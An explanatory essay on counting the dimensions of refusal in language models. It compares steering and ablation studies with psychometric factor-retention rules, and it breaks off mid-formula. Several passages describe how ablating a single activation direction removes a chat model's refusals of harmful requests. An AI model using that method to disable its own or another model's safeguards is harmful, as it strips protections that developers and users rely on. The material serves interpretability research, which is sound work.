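# How many dimensions refusal has in a language model, and whether its axes can be named

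## What does it mean to say that refusal has one dimension, or five?

Refusal is when a language model declines to carry out a request. For example, a chat model asked how to poison a neighbour normally replies that it cannot help. Developers produce this behaviour by fine-tuning, which is further training after the model has learned to continue text in general. Refusal is one of the main safeguards on public models. It fails when a model answers a request it should have refused, or when it refuses a harmless one, which researchers call over-refusal.

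Researchers study refusal by looking for directions in the model's internal numbers along which refused and answered prompts differ, then changing those numbers to see whether the model stops refusing. Published counts of these directions range from one to more than five. Some of this variation reflects real disagreement about how models work, but much of it arises because people use the word "dimension" for several different counts. Researchers in psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, have faced a similar problem for more than a century in trying to determine how many abilities, and which ones, underlie a table of test scores.

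### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them:

x(next layer) = x(this layer) + what the layer computes

Part of what each layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and part comes from a small network that works on each token separately. The running vector at a token is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token, so whatever makes the model more likely to begin with "I'm sorry" than "Sure" must pass through these vectors at some point.

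*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) reports vectors of 1,536 numbers for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 numbers for one with 14 billion. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets.) Three coordinates are enough to show the ideas.

A direction is a vector r of length one. How far an activation x extends along it is given by the number rᵀx, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For x = (4, 3, 0) and r = (1, 0, 0), the result is 4. For the slanted direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), it is 2.4 + 2.4 = 4.8. A direction does not have to line up with a single coordinate, and the directions that researchers find in practice spread over thousands of them.

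Several directions span a subspace, the set of all vectors made by scaling and adding them. The rank is the number of directions that are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others. The vectors (4, 3, 0) and (4, −3, 0) have rank two and span the plane of points whose third coordinate is zero. Adding (8, 0, 0) leaves the rank at two because that vector is the sum of the first two. A basis is one choice of axes for the subspace. One basis for this plane is (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and there are infinitely many others.

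The usual way to get a direction for refusal is the difference in means. Collect activations on a set of harmful prompts and on a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position, and subtract the averages:

v = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Dividing v by its own length gives the direction r. Two operations then use r while the model runs. Steering adds a multiple of it,

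x′ = x + αr,

where α sets the strength and a negative α pushes the other way. Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along it:

x′ = x − r rᵀx

Here rᵀx is the scalar component of x along r. Multiplying it by r gives a vector, which the formula subtracts from x. With r = (1, 0, 0), ablation turns (4, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0). To ablate a whole subspace, we compute x − RRᵀx, where the columns of the matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. Ablating the plane above turns (4, 3, 0) into (0, 0, 0).

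Steering along r tests whether adding more of it is sufficient to make a model refuse requests it would otherwise answer, while ablating r tests whether refusal depends on having some of it. Ablation also sets the component along r to zero, which may not be its value on harmless prompts. According to *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023), activations are typically offset from the origin in a consistent direction. A difference in means is unaffected because the shared offset cancels in the subtraction, but ablation removes any part of the offset that lies along r.

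### The finding of 2024

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, tried both operations on 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed differences in means from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts. This gave one candidate vector for each layer and position, and they chose among them by how well each controlled refusal on a separate set of prompts. They then tested each intervention on 100 new prompts.

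In each of 13 models, Arditi and colleagues found one direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing most harmful requests, and whose addition made it refuse harmless ones. On Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, removing the direction reduced the share of answers to harmful prompts that contained a stock refusal phrase from 0.95 to 0.01. The share that a safety classifier judged safe fell from 0.97 to 0.15. So at least 14% of the answers contained no stock refusal phrase but were still judged safe; some of these may have been evasive or useless. The suppression rate (the share of normally refused prompts that a model answers after an intervention) is therefore near 99% or near 85%, depending on what counts as an answer. Either figure is very high for removing one direction out of thousands.

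Ablating the direction left the model's other abilities mostly intact, except on TruthfulQA, a test made of questions that invite popular misconceptions. When Wollschläger and colleagues repeated the ablation with their own difference-in-means directions, the TruthfulQA score of Gemma 2 2B (a small Google model) dropped from 55.8 to 47.8, and that of Llama-3 8B from 52.8 to 48.7. Perhaps this is because a good answer to a TruthfulQA question, like a refusal, often has to reject the premise. In any case, the direction affects a little more than the decision to decline harmful requests.

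"One-dimensional" here describes the vector that the experimenters used. They ablated the direction at every layer and every token position, so that no later layer could write it back in, but added the steering vector at only one layer. The result shows that one direction is enough. It does not show that no other direction would have worked, because a search that stops at the first success can't rule out others. It also doesn't establish what the direction represents. The harmful prompts differed from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in drawing a refusal, and a difference in means includes every systematic difference between the two sets. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the meaning of the direction "remains unclear".

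Later work has made it an open question whether the refusal direction is unique. Wollschläger and colleagues found sets of up to five perpendicular directions, each of which controls refusal by itself. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that eleven kinds of refusal have distinct directions, but that steering along any of them has much the same effect.

### The factor model

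Psychometricians reason about hidden dimensions with the factor model. Suppose that a thousand people sit a test of ten items. People who do well on one vocabulary item tend to do well on the others, and the model explains such correlations by a small number of unobserved variables, the factors. In words, each score is a weighted sum of the person's factors plus something peculiar to that item. In symbols,

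x = Λf + e,

where x is the list of one person's scores (measured from the average of each item), f is the much shorter list of that person's factors, e is the part specific to each item, and Λ is a table of weights. The weights are the loadings. Each column of Λ belongs to one factor and records how strongly that factor enters every item.

If the factors are uncorrelated and each has variance one, the model implies that the covariances among the items equal ΛΛᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ has the item-specific variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For example, if three items, each scaled to variance one, load 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 on a single factor, their correlations must be 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. If the observed correlations are close to these, one factor accounts for the data. If the first two items correlate at 0.9 instead, they share something that the single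 factor leaves out.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same equation to language models, with a diagonal noise term and with the activation in place of the test scores. The terms correspond as follows.

| Psychometrics | Language model |
|---|---|
| Respondent | Prompt |
| Test item | Coordinate of the activation |
| Score on an item | Number at that coordinate |
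| Column of loadings | Direction in activation space |
| Factor score | How much of that direction the prompt's activation contains |
| Factor space (everything the columns of Λ span) | Subspace for a behaviour |

A psychometrician who asks how many factors lie behind a test is asking how many columns Λ has. A researcher who asks how many dimensions refusal has may be asking the same thing. However, as Shafran and colleagues point out, the data determine the subspace that the columns of Λ span, but not which axes to draw in it.

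In their own use of the factor model, they divided the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B into as many as 32,000 regions and fitted a separate one to each region. They set the number of factors to ten in every region, rather than trying to discover it, as a compromise between detail and the amount of computation. That is a sensible engineering choice, but the number ten is not evidence about the activations.

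The analogy is weaker in places than the table suggests. People write test items to measure something specific, such as skill with fractions, but nobody designed the coordinates of the residual stream to measure anything. In theory, any other set of perpendicular axes should serve the model equally well. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports that the coordinates do have special significance in practice. It tentatively attributes this to Adam, an algorithm commonly used to adjust parameters during training, which rescales each coordinate separately.

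The choice of coordinates matters for the noise term, because the factor model assumes that whatever is left over after the factors is specific to single items, and this can be true in one set of coordinates and false in another. Suppose that the noise on two coordinates has variances 1 and 3 and no correlation. If the axes are turned by 45 degrees, the same noise has variance 2 on each new axis and a covariance of size 1 between them. An analyst working in the turned coordinates would see a correlation and might add a factor to explain it. This isn't a concern with a vocabulary test, because nobody would think of analysing "item 3 plus item 7" instead of item 3. With activations the choice of coordinates needs a justification, and a side effect of the training algorithm is a weak one.

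A larger gap is that the equation x = Λf + e describes how activations vary from prompt to prompt but doesn't include refusal. Whether the language model refuses depends on a further function of the activations, the readout. Researchers can also intervene on a language model by adding two units of a direction to an activation, which is a routine experiment, whereas a psychometrician can't add two units of verbal ability to a respondent between test items. Researchers can therefore count dimensions in a language model in ways that they can't with test scores, and these counts need not agree with the number of factors.

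### Spread, prediction and control

One way to count dimensions, and the closest to psychometrics, is to count the directions over which the differences between harmful and harmless activations extend. Taken literally, this count is useless on real data because every prompt has its own idiosyncrasies. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) collected 200 such differences for each of the two kinds of refusal they studied. In a space with thousands of coordinates, 200 noisy vectors will almost certainly have rank 200, so the literal count would be 200 dimensions, even if most of them were noise. A useful count includes only the dimensions that are larger than noise would produce, which requires a retention rule, a rule for deciding how many dimensions to keep.

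The dimension of refusal can also mean the number of directions one must measure to predict whether the model will refuse. Researchers often study this by fitting a linear classifier, which computes wᵀx for some vector w and predicts refusal when the result is above a threshold. Such a classifier uses one direction by construction, so a report that it "found one refusal direction" does not show how many are needed. If the classifier predicts refusal perfectly, however, one direction is enough.

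Predicting refusal takes more than one direction when the boundary between refusing and answering bends. Suppose that a model refuses whenever either of its first two coordinates exceeds 2. It refuses at (3, 0) and at (0, 3), and it answers at (0, 0) and at (1.5, 1.5). Predicting this behavior takes two dimensions, because no threshold on a single direction can reproduce it. The point (1.5, 1.5) is halfway between the two refused points, so any weighted sum of the coordinates that is above a threshold at both of them is also above it at (1.5, 1.5), where the model answers.

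Then there is control, the count of how many directions one has to change in order to switch refusal on and off. In the example just given the answer is one. Steering far enough along the first coordinate makes the model refuse anything. Ablating the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns (3, 0) into (1.5, −1.5) and (0, 3) into (−1.5, 1.5), and since no coordinate now exceeds 2 the model answers both. So a behaviour can take two dimensions to predict and one to control, at least on these four prompts. (A refused point farther out, such as (5, 0), would survive the ablation as (2.5, −2.5). Control is always control over some set of prompts.)

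Wang and colleagues define the control count as a behaviour's steering dimensionality, the smallest number of dimensions t such that steering along a subspace of that size reliably produces the behaviour and ablating the subspace suppresses it. Enlarging the subspace should also not weaken control while it has fewer than t dimensions, and should bring little or no improvement after that. An intervention succeeds only if the response stays coherent, since otherwise making the model produce gibberish could count as suppressing refusal. By this standard, they found that refusal of harmful requests has one dimension in the two small models they tested. For refusals in general contexts, such as when a model is instructed to refuse everything, even five dimensions did not give reliable control.

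Under this definition, the dimension of refusal is the size of the smallest subspace that works. Wollschläger and colleagues measure nearly the opposite with their five dimensions, which is how many dimensions a set of directions can span if every direction in it must work on its own. The two numbers are compatible as long as one is a minimum and five is a maximum, since a single direction can be enough even when several would each work. Whether those directions all work through the same mechanism is a separate question.

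### How centring can discard the direction that matters

The counts can also agree on a number and disagree about everything else. Take two harmful prompts on different topics, and subtract from each the activation of a matching harmless prompt. Suppose that the two differences are

d₁ = (4, 3, 0) and d₂ = (4, −3, 0).

Both prompts shift the first coordinate by 4. They shift the second coordinate in opposite directions because their topics differ. Suppose also that the harmless activations are at the origin, and that the model refuses whenever the first coordinate exceeds 2.

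The second-moment matrix, the average of d dᵀ over the two differences, measures their spread. Its diagonal entries for the first and second coordinates are (16 + 16)/2 = 16 and (9 + 9)/2 = 9, and the cross term is (12 − 12)/2 = 0. Each eigenvalue is the average squared extent of the differences along the corresponding eigenvector. Here the eigenvalues are 16, 9 and 0, so the differences spread over two dimensions, most widely along the refusal coordinate.

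Principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the main axes of variation in data, begins by centring the data, or subtracting the average from every point. The average difference here is (4, 0, 0), so centring leaves (0, 3, 0) and (0, −3, 0). The eigenvalues become 9, 0 and 0, and PCA returns one dimension, the topic axis. The first coordinate drops out because every harmful prompt shifts it by the same amount.

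Only the first coordinate controls refusal in this example, so control also has one dimension. Ablating that coordinate turns (4, 3, 0) into (0, 3, 0), and the model answers. Ablating the axis that PCA found turns (4, 3, 0) into (4, 0, 0), and the model still refuses. PCA and intervention each find one dimension, but the two directions are at right angles, so comparing only the counts would hide the disagreement.

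Centring is harmless in psychometrics, where the average score on a test item mostly reflects how hard the item is and the aim is to study how people differ. But in a set of harmful-minus-harmless differences, the average is the effect under study, so centring removes it. Running PCA on the raw activations, harmful and harmless together, avoids losing the effect entirely, but it can still rank topic above refusal. With the two harmful activations above and two harmless ones at the origin, the eigenvalues are 4.5 for the topic axis and 4 for the refusal axis, so anyone who keeps only the largest component loses the refusal axis.

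Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, make the same point in general form. If every harmful prompt differs from its partner by exactly the same vector, the difference in means recovers that vector, but the differences have no first principal component because they do not vary. They also prove that, of all fixed vectors added to the activations of one set, the mean difference brings them closest to their partners in the other, as measured by average squared distance. A vector could do well on distance and still have little effect on behaviour, so their experiments provide separate evidence. They tested a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model on multiple-choice questions about refusal. The average probability of the intended answer was 87.5% when steering with the mean difference, 64.5% with the first principal component of the differences, and 64.9%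 with that of the raw activations. The mean difference also did better on all six of the other behaviours they tested. However, the comparison covers only one model, and choosing between two printed answers is a much simpler task than refusing a request in conversation.

Wang and colleagues provide a test closer to actual refusal. They extracted directions from the same differences with centring (by PCA) and without it (by singular value decomposition, which finds the main axes of the uncentred data, and by averaging within clusters). On Llama-3.1-8B, they report effective control over the refusal of harmful requests only for the two uncentred methods. On Qwen2.5-3B, all three worked. PCA may have worked there because harmful prompts differ in how strongly they shift the refusal coordinate. If the two differences above were (8, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), the average would still be (4, 0, 0), but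 centring would leave (4, 1, 0) and (−4, −1, 0). The main axis would then be (0.97, 0.24, 0), which almost coincides with the refusal coordinate. PCA would find the direction that controls refusal because the prompts vary more in the strength of that shift than in topic, and this variation depends as much on the choice of prompts as on the model.

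## How do psychometricians decide how many factors to keep?

Test scores rarely show a clean break between factors and noise, so different retention rules can give very different numbers of factors. *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes a questionnaire built from 103 candidate items. On the same answers, Kaiser's criterion gave eight factors, parallel analysis gave six, and a visual check called the scree test gave two, which is the number the researchers kept.

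Most rules start from the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix of the items. When each item is rescaled to variance one, these eigenvalues are the variances of the data along its principal components, and they add up to the number of items. If ten items were completely uncorrelated, every eigenvalue would be one. If all ten measured exactly the same thing, the first eigenvalue would be ten and the rest zero. Real tests fall in between, and a retention rule sets how large an eigenvalue must be for its factor to be kept.

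### Kaiser's rule and the scree test

Kaiser's rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above one, on the grounds that a factor should account for more variance than a single item does. Braeken and van Assen (2017), in *An Empirical Kaiser Criterion*, give a second justification from Kaiser: a factor can have positive reliability (the items measure it with some consistency) only if its eigenvalue is above one.

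Both arguments are about the whole population. In a sample, chance correlations between items push some eigenvalues above one even when there are no factors. Braeken and van Assen simulated an eight-item test with two uncorrelated factors, with four items loading on each at 0.4. In the population, the first two eigenvalues are 1 + 3 × 0.4² = 1.48 and the other six are 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. In samples of 100 people, the third eigenvalue averaged 1.10, so Kaiser's rule would often count a third factor that doesn't exist.

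Kaiser's rule can also miss a real factor. When two factors correlate, the first component absorbs some of the variance of both. If the factors in this example correlated at 0.8, the second population eigenvalue would be 1.48 − 4 × 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.97, and the rule would discard the second factor no matter how many people took the test. Overcounting is much more common, though. Methodologists have advised against the rule for decades, but it is still the default in popular statistical software. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* (Cosemans, Rosseel and Gelper, 2021) cites a review in which 55% of studies still used it.

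Cattell's scree test replaces the fixed threshold with a graph. The analyst plots the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, looks for the elbow where the curve flattens, and keeps the factors before it. Noise should produce a gentle slope of similar eigenvalues, so a sharp drop marks the end of the important factors. In the value-alignment questionnaire, the eigenvalues fell from 7.58 for the second factor to 2.57 for the third and then levelled off, so the researchers kept two.

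People can disagree about where the elbow is. They also misapply the test: van der Eijk and Rose (2015), in *Risky Business*, note that researchers frequently keep the component at the elbow itself, which should be the first one they drop. The acceleration factor is a version of the test that needs no graph. For each eigenvalue it computes

(previous eigenvalue) − 2 × (this eigenvalue) + (next eigenvalue),

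which is largest where the curve bends most, and it keeps the components before that point. With eigenvalues of 5, 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the value is 3.9 at the second and 0 at the third, so one component stays. But with 5, 2, 0.5 and 0.4, the values are 1.5 and 1.4, and the method still keeps only one, even though the second component is four times the size of the third. A dominant first factor makes this version of the scree test undercount.

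### Parallel analysis

Horn proposed parallel analysis in 1965 to deal with chance correlations. The procedure is as follows:

1. Generate random data with as many people and items as the real data but no factors.
2. Compute the eigenvalues, and repeat many times.
3. Compare the first real eigenvalue with the first random ones, the second with the second, and so on.
4. Stop at the first real eigenvalue that is not larger than its random counterparts.

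Horn required an eigenvalue to exceed the average of its counterparts. Many analysts now use the 95th percentile, which is stricter.

A popular variant shuffles the real data instead of simulating new data. The analyst randomly reorders the answers to each item separately. Each item keeps the same set of answers, so the analyst doesn't have to assume that the scores follow a bell curve. But each row now mixes answers from many people, so any correlation between items is due to chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this method to benchmark scores, with AI models in place of people. On a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which is high enough to keep the factor under Kaiser's rule. With so few models, however, chance alone could plausibly produce a value that high, since the 95th percentile over 10,000 shuffles was 1.92.

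*Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2019) proves that the shuffling method works under certain conditions. A factor is a pattern that runs across many columns, and shuffling breaks it up into something that looks like noise. Real noise looks the same after shuffling as before, so the shuffled data show how large an eigenvalue noise can produce. The proof requires many variables, and each factor must load on more than a few of them. It also covers only factors that are clearly larger than the noise; parallel analysis does not find smaller ones.

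Step 3 is flawed because the random data have no factors, which makes them the right comparison for the first eigenvalue but not for the second. Once the analyst has accepted one factor, the test should be whether the second eigenvalue is larger than it would be if there were exactly one. Revised parallel analysis therefore simulates data with one factor to test for a second, data with two factors to test for a third, and so on. The next eigenvalue sufficiency test (NEST) works the same way but estimates the loadings differently.

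### Rules based on what is left between items

In Velicer's minimum average partial method, the analyst removes the first component from every item and averages the squared correlations between what is left of the items (the partial correlations). The analyst repeats this with the first two components removed, then three, and so on, and keeps the number of components whose removal gives the smallest average.

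Suppose four items all correlate with each other at 0.5, so the average squared correlation is 0.25. Removing the first component leaves partial correlations of −1/3 between every pair, which lowers the average squared correlation to 0.11. Removing a second component raises it to at least 0.33, because what remains of the four items lies in only two dimensions and must be correlated. The average is lowest after one component is removed, and one is the correct number of factors because a single factor with loadings of about 0.71 explains all the correlations. Removing a component lowers the average as long as the component reflects variance that the items share, and raises it once the component mostly reflects variance specific to single items.

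Exploratory graph analysis treats the items as a network. It estimates the correlation between each pair of items while holding the other items constant, sets the small correlations to zero, and draws the rest as links. Items that depend on the same factor should form a tightly linked group. A clustering algorithm finds the groups by comparing where random walks along the links lead from each item, and the number of groups is the number of factors. The original method had trouble recognising a single factor, because its measure of a good grouping penalises putting everything into one group. The improved version avoids this by adding four artificial items that form their own group.

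### How often the rules are right

Since nobody knows the true number of factors behind a real test, researchers compare rules on simulated data. Cosemans and colleagues simulated 20 items, each loading on only one of three major factors. They added 200 minor factors of steadily decreasing strength, because real scores reflect many small influences that no one intends to model. They varied the sample size (100 or 1,000 people), the correlation between the major factors (0 or 0.5), and the share of each item's variance that the major factors explain (20–40% or 60–80%). They generated 1,000 samples for each of the eight combinations and counted a rule as correct if it selected three factors.

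The table shows the probability of a right answer when the major factors are uncorrelated, as predicted by a regression that Cosemans and colleagues fitted to their results. "Weak" and "strong" refer to the share of variance that the major factors explain.

| Rule | Weak, 100 people | Weak, 1,000 people | Strong, 100 people | Strong, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's rule | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
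| Scree test (acceleration factor) | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Parallel analysis (95th percentile) | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Revised parallel analysis | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Minimum average partial | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Exploratory graph analysis | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Kaiser's rule almost never gave the right number of factors, and at worst it overcounted by nearly four on average. The scree test had an accuracy of about 0.85 with strong factors, but this dropped to 0.02 when the factors correlated at 0.5, and the test then undercounted by about two. Parallel analysis was very accurate with strong factors but very inaccurate with weak ones, where it overcounted by about two or three.

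Strangely, parallel analysis did worse with more people, and the revised version much worse, probably because of the minor factors. These factors do influence the scores, and 1,000 people provide enough data to tell them apart from noise. Revised parallel analysis allows for the factors it has already accepted, so it is especially good at detecting the next small one. The simulation counts this as a mistake because only the three major factors are correct by its definition.

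Exploratory graph analysis has the best record overall, although parallel analysis was slightly ahead with strong factors and 100 people. The design may have favored exploratory graph analysis, because each item loaded on just one major factor and the method puts each item in just one group. Items that depend on two factors would be a harder test.

Two simulation studies from 2025 found different methods to be the most accurate. Caron (2025), in *A Comparison of the Next Eigenvalue Sufficiency Test to Other Stopping Rules*, simulated 24 items with one to eight factors and no minor factors, in 360 scenarios with 1,000 repetitions each. The next eigenvalue sufficiency test was the most accurate overall, followed by parallel analysis, and both were right nearly every time when there were one or two factors. *A Comparison of Methods for Determining the Number of Factors to Retain* (2025) tested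 items with two or four answer categories. The next eigenvalue sufficiency test was among the less accurate methods when the data had a single factor. When there were three or five factors, methods that choose the number of factors by how well they predict new data were among the best. When loadings were 0.65 or lower and the factors correlated at 0.8, even the best methods were right about 40% of the time or less.

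One response is to use several rules and see whether they agree, as the 2025 comparison recommends. But agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the rules use the same eigenvalues and so tend to be wrong in the same way. *semanticfa* (2026) describes software for analysing the wording of questionnaire items. One function in the software reports the number of factors chosen by most of up to five criteria, but the paper cautions that the criteria are not independent. Using several rules also lets researchers report only the rule whose result they like. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommend combining theory with parallel analysis and a scree test, and reporting the result of every rule tried.

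### The noise edge

Parallel analysis uses simulation to estimate something that mathematicians can calculate. Suppose that n people answer p uncorrelated items, each with variance one. If n and p are both large, the largest eigenvalue in the sample will be close to

(1 + √(p/n))²,

which is the upper edge of the range of eigenvalues that noise produces. When there are fewer items than people, the lower edge is (1 − √(p/n))². With 10 items and 300 people, noise eigenvalues run from about 0.67 to 1.40, even though every population eigenvalue is exactly one. With 100 items and the same 300 people, the upper edge is 2.49. The more items there are for each person, the more room there is for chance correlations to line up in some direction.

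Dobriban and Owen (2019), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, use the noise edge directly as the threshold and keep every component whose eigenvalue is above it. If the items have different variances, the edge has no such simple formula, so they compute it numerically. Their method was 10 to 15 times faster than parallel analysis in their tests, and it gives the same result every time, whereas the result of parallel analysis can change slightly with each new set of random data.

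Both methods have a problem that Dobriban named shadowing, in which a very strong factor can hide weaker ones. Shuffling a column preserves the variance that the factors contributed to it, so that variance is counted as noise. The noise edge also includes factor variance, because it is calculated from the total variance of each item. A very strong factor therefore raises the threshold too high for weaker factors. Dobriban and Owen give the example of school tests, in which a large overall ability factor can hide more specific skills.

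They demonstrated this with 500 simulated people, 300 variables and two factors. They held the weaker factor at a strength of 6, on a scale where a factor on its own becomes detectable at about 2, and increased the strength of the other. The noise-edge method began to miss the weaker factor when the stronger one reached about 30, and missed it consistently by 40.

Their remedy is deflation, in which the analyst accepts the first factor, subtracts its estimated contribution from the data, recalculates the noise edge from what remains, and tests the next component against the new, lower threshold. In the simulation, this recovered the weaker factor however strong the other one was, though it sometimes found slightly too many factors. The risk is that removing each factor lowers the threshold for the next.

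This happened with a data set of 1,043 people from 51 populations, described by 9,730 genetic variants. With more variables than people, as is also common with activations, the noise edge is high, at about 16.4. Parallel analysis still kept 212 factors and the noise-edge method kept 122. With deflation, the threshold fell until the method had accepted 1,042 factors, the maximum for these data. Dobriban and Owen then tried a stricter form of deflation, which removes a factor only if the data are good enough to estimate its direction accurately, and this kept four factors. They could see clear structure in plots of at least the first eight components, so they regard four as cautious and the larger counts as far more than the data can support.

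### One questionnaire, several counts

The same disagreements appear on a much smaller scale in a questionnaire about euthanasia. Lerma-García, Parra-Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluation of the psychometric properties of ATE following changes in euthanasia regulations*, had 778 healthcare professionals in Spain rate ten statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The first three eigenvalues were 5.139, 1.179 and 0.872. In 1,000 random data sets, the corresponding 95th percentiles were 1.229, 1.163 and 1.116. Parallel analysis and Kaiser's rule therefore both keep two factors, though in parallel analysis the second eigenvalue exceeds its percentile by only 0.016.

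The other counts in this example are approximate calculations from the published eigenvalues, and Lerma-García and colleagues did not make them. The noise edge is

(1 + √(10/778))² = (1 + 0.113)² ≈ 1.24,

very close to the simulated 1.229 for the first eigenvalue. The second eigenvalue, 1.179, is below it, so the noise-edge method keeps one factor. It is stricter than parallel analysis here because it holds every eigenvalue to the standard for the largest one, while parallel analysis compares the second with the second. The acceleration factor also gives one, since the curve bends most at the second eigenvalue.

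For deflation, we subtract the first component. It accounts for 5.139 of the total variance of 10, which leaves 4.861, or an average of about 0.49 per item. If all of that were noise, the edge would be about 0.49 × 1.24 ≈ 0.60. The second eigenvalue is nearly twice this. Removing the second component as well leaves 0.37 per item and a threshold of 0.46, and the third eigenvalue, 0.872, passes easily. So at least three factors survive. (This treats the leftover variance as equal across items, which is only roughly true.)

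| Rule | Threshold for 2nd eigenvalue (1.179) | Threshold for 3rd eigenvalue (0.872) | Factors kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise edge | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1 |
| Parallel analysis | 1.163 | 1.116 | 2 |
| Kaiser's rule | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Noise edge with deflation | 0.60 | 0.46 | at least 3 |

If we continue the calculation, deflation never stops. After three removals, the remaining seven eigenvalues add up to 2.81, so the largest is at least 0.40, while the threshold has dropped to 0.35. The same thing happens at every later step until all ten components are kept. We shouldn't conclude from this that there are many hidden attitudes to euthanasia, because the result is partly an artefact of having so few items. The calculation spreads the leftover variance over ten items when it occupies only seven dimensions, so it underestimates how large the remaining eigenvalues would be by chance. With thousands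 of variables, losing three dimensions would make almost no difference.

Braeken and van Assen's empirical Kaiser criterion corrects for this by averaging over the remaining dimensions. The thresholds for the second and third eigenvalues are then about 0.67 and 0.57, and three factors still pass. But the criterion also sets a minimum threshold of one, based on Kaiser's argument about reliability, which brings the number of factors back to two. The choice between two and three therefore depends on whether a factor that explains less variance than a single item is worth keeping.

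The second factor is also open to doubt. Van der Eijk and Rose simulated 2,400 sets of five-point items that all measured a single dimension, and found that parallel analysis often kept too many factors, particularly with more than eight items and ordinary correlations. *Overfactoring in rating scale data* reports that parallel analysis identified a single factor in only about half of the simulated samples. One cause is that coarse answer categories weaken the correlation between items with differently skewed answers, so items can group by skew instead of by what they measure. In the euthanasia questionnaire, the four items that make up one of the two factors are also the four with the most skewed answers, although the fourth is only slightly more skewed than the next item. The four also share the wording "If a patient...", so skew isn't the only possible explanation.

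Lerma-García and colleagues also compared models with one to four factors on half of the sample. The three-factor model fitted best, with an error index (RMSEA) of 0.062, against 0.069 for two factors and 0.090 for one. But the items of its third factor had a reliability of 0.67, below the usual standard of 0.70, and the researchers settled on two factors. That is a reasonable decision if the aim is a questionnaire whose subscales give consistent scores, but it doesn't show that people have exactly two attitudes.

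### What the count is for

Preacher, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Optimal Number of Factors in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, argue that the search for a true number of factors is badly posed, and that researchers should first say what they want the factors for. One goal is to find the model that most closely describes the population, and another is to find the model that will best fit a new sample. Adding a factor lets a model describe the population more closely, but it also means estimating more loadings from the same data, each with some error. In a small sample, the extra error can outweigh the gain, so the model that predicts best may have fewer factors than the one closest to the truth. With very large samples, both goals tend to lead to the same number of factors.

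Someone who wants to interpret the factors may need a more sensitive rule. If we already know that a test has a strong general factor, we want to know what other factors it has, so a method that suffers from shadowing is a poor choice. For denoising, which means recovering the part of the data that isn't noise, a factor helps only if we can estimate its direction accurately enough, because keeping or subtracting a badly estimated direction adds error. Dobriban and Owen point out that the best number of factors for denoising can be much smaller than the number that exist, which is why their stricter method kept only four in the genetic data.

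Minor factors make it unclear what it means for a factor to exist. According to Preacher and colleagues, Cattell thought that the correct number of factors was probably much larger than the number of items, and that the useful question was how many were worth keeping. On this view, three of the six factors that parallel analysis finds in Cosemans and colleagues' data may be real but unimportant. Collecting more data doesn't resolve this, because a rule that accounts for the factors already found can detect smaller influences in a larger sample, and researchers still have to decide which are too small to matter.

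## Do those rules work on a language model's activations?

Psychometricians designed the retention rules for questionnaires, which usually have many more respondents than items. Activation data often has the reverse, with a few hundred prompts and coordinates that may number 4,096. The formula for the noise edge still applies when coordinates outnumber prompts, but activations mostly violate its assumptions about noise.

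### Two hundred prompts of pure noise

Suppose that we collect activations on 200 prompts and that they contain only noise: each of the 4,096 coordinates has variance one, and none correlates with any other. Every population eigenvalue is then one. But 200 centred points span at most 199 dimensions, so the total variance of 4,096 has to fit into those, and the non-zero sample eigenvalues average about 20.6. With γ = p/n = 4,096/200 = 20.48, they lie between

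(√γ − 1)² ≈ 12.4 and (√γ + 1)² ≈ 30.5.

Kaiser's rule therefore keeps all 199 components. A rule that keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep about 170. The noise edge works much better, because the largest noise eigenvalue stays within a few tenths of 30.5 from sample to sample.

Now add one real component, a direction along which the activations have variance ℓ instead of one. If ℓ is too small, the largest sample eigenvalue looks just as it would without the component. *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the point where the component starts to show the BBP transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. It occurs at

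ℓ = 1 + √γ ≈ 5.5.

Above this point, the component produces a sample eigenvalue close to ℓ(1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)). The estimated direction is still inaccurate. Its squared cosine with the true direction (the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular) is about

(1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

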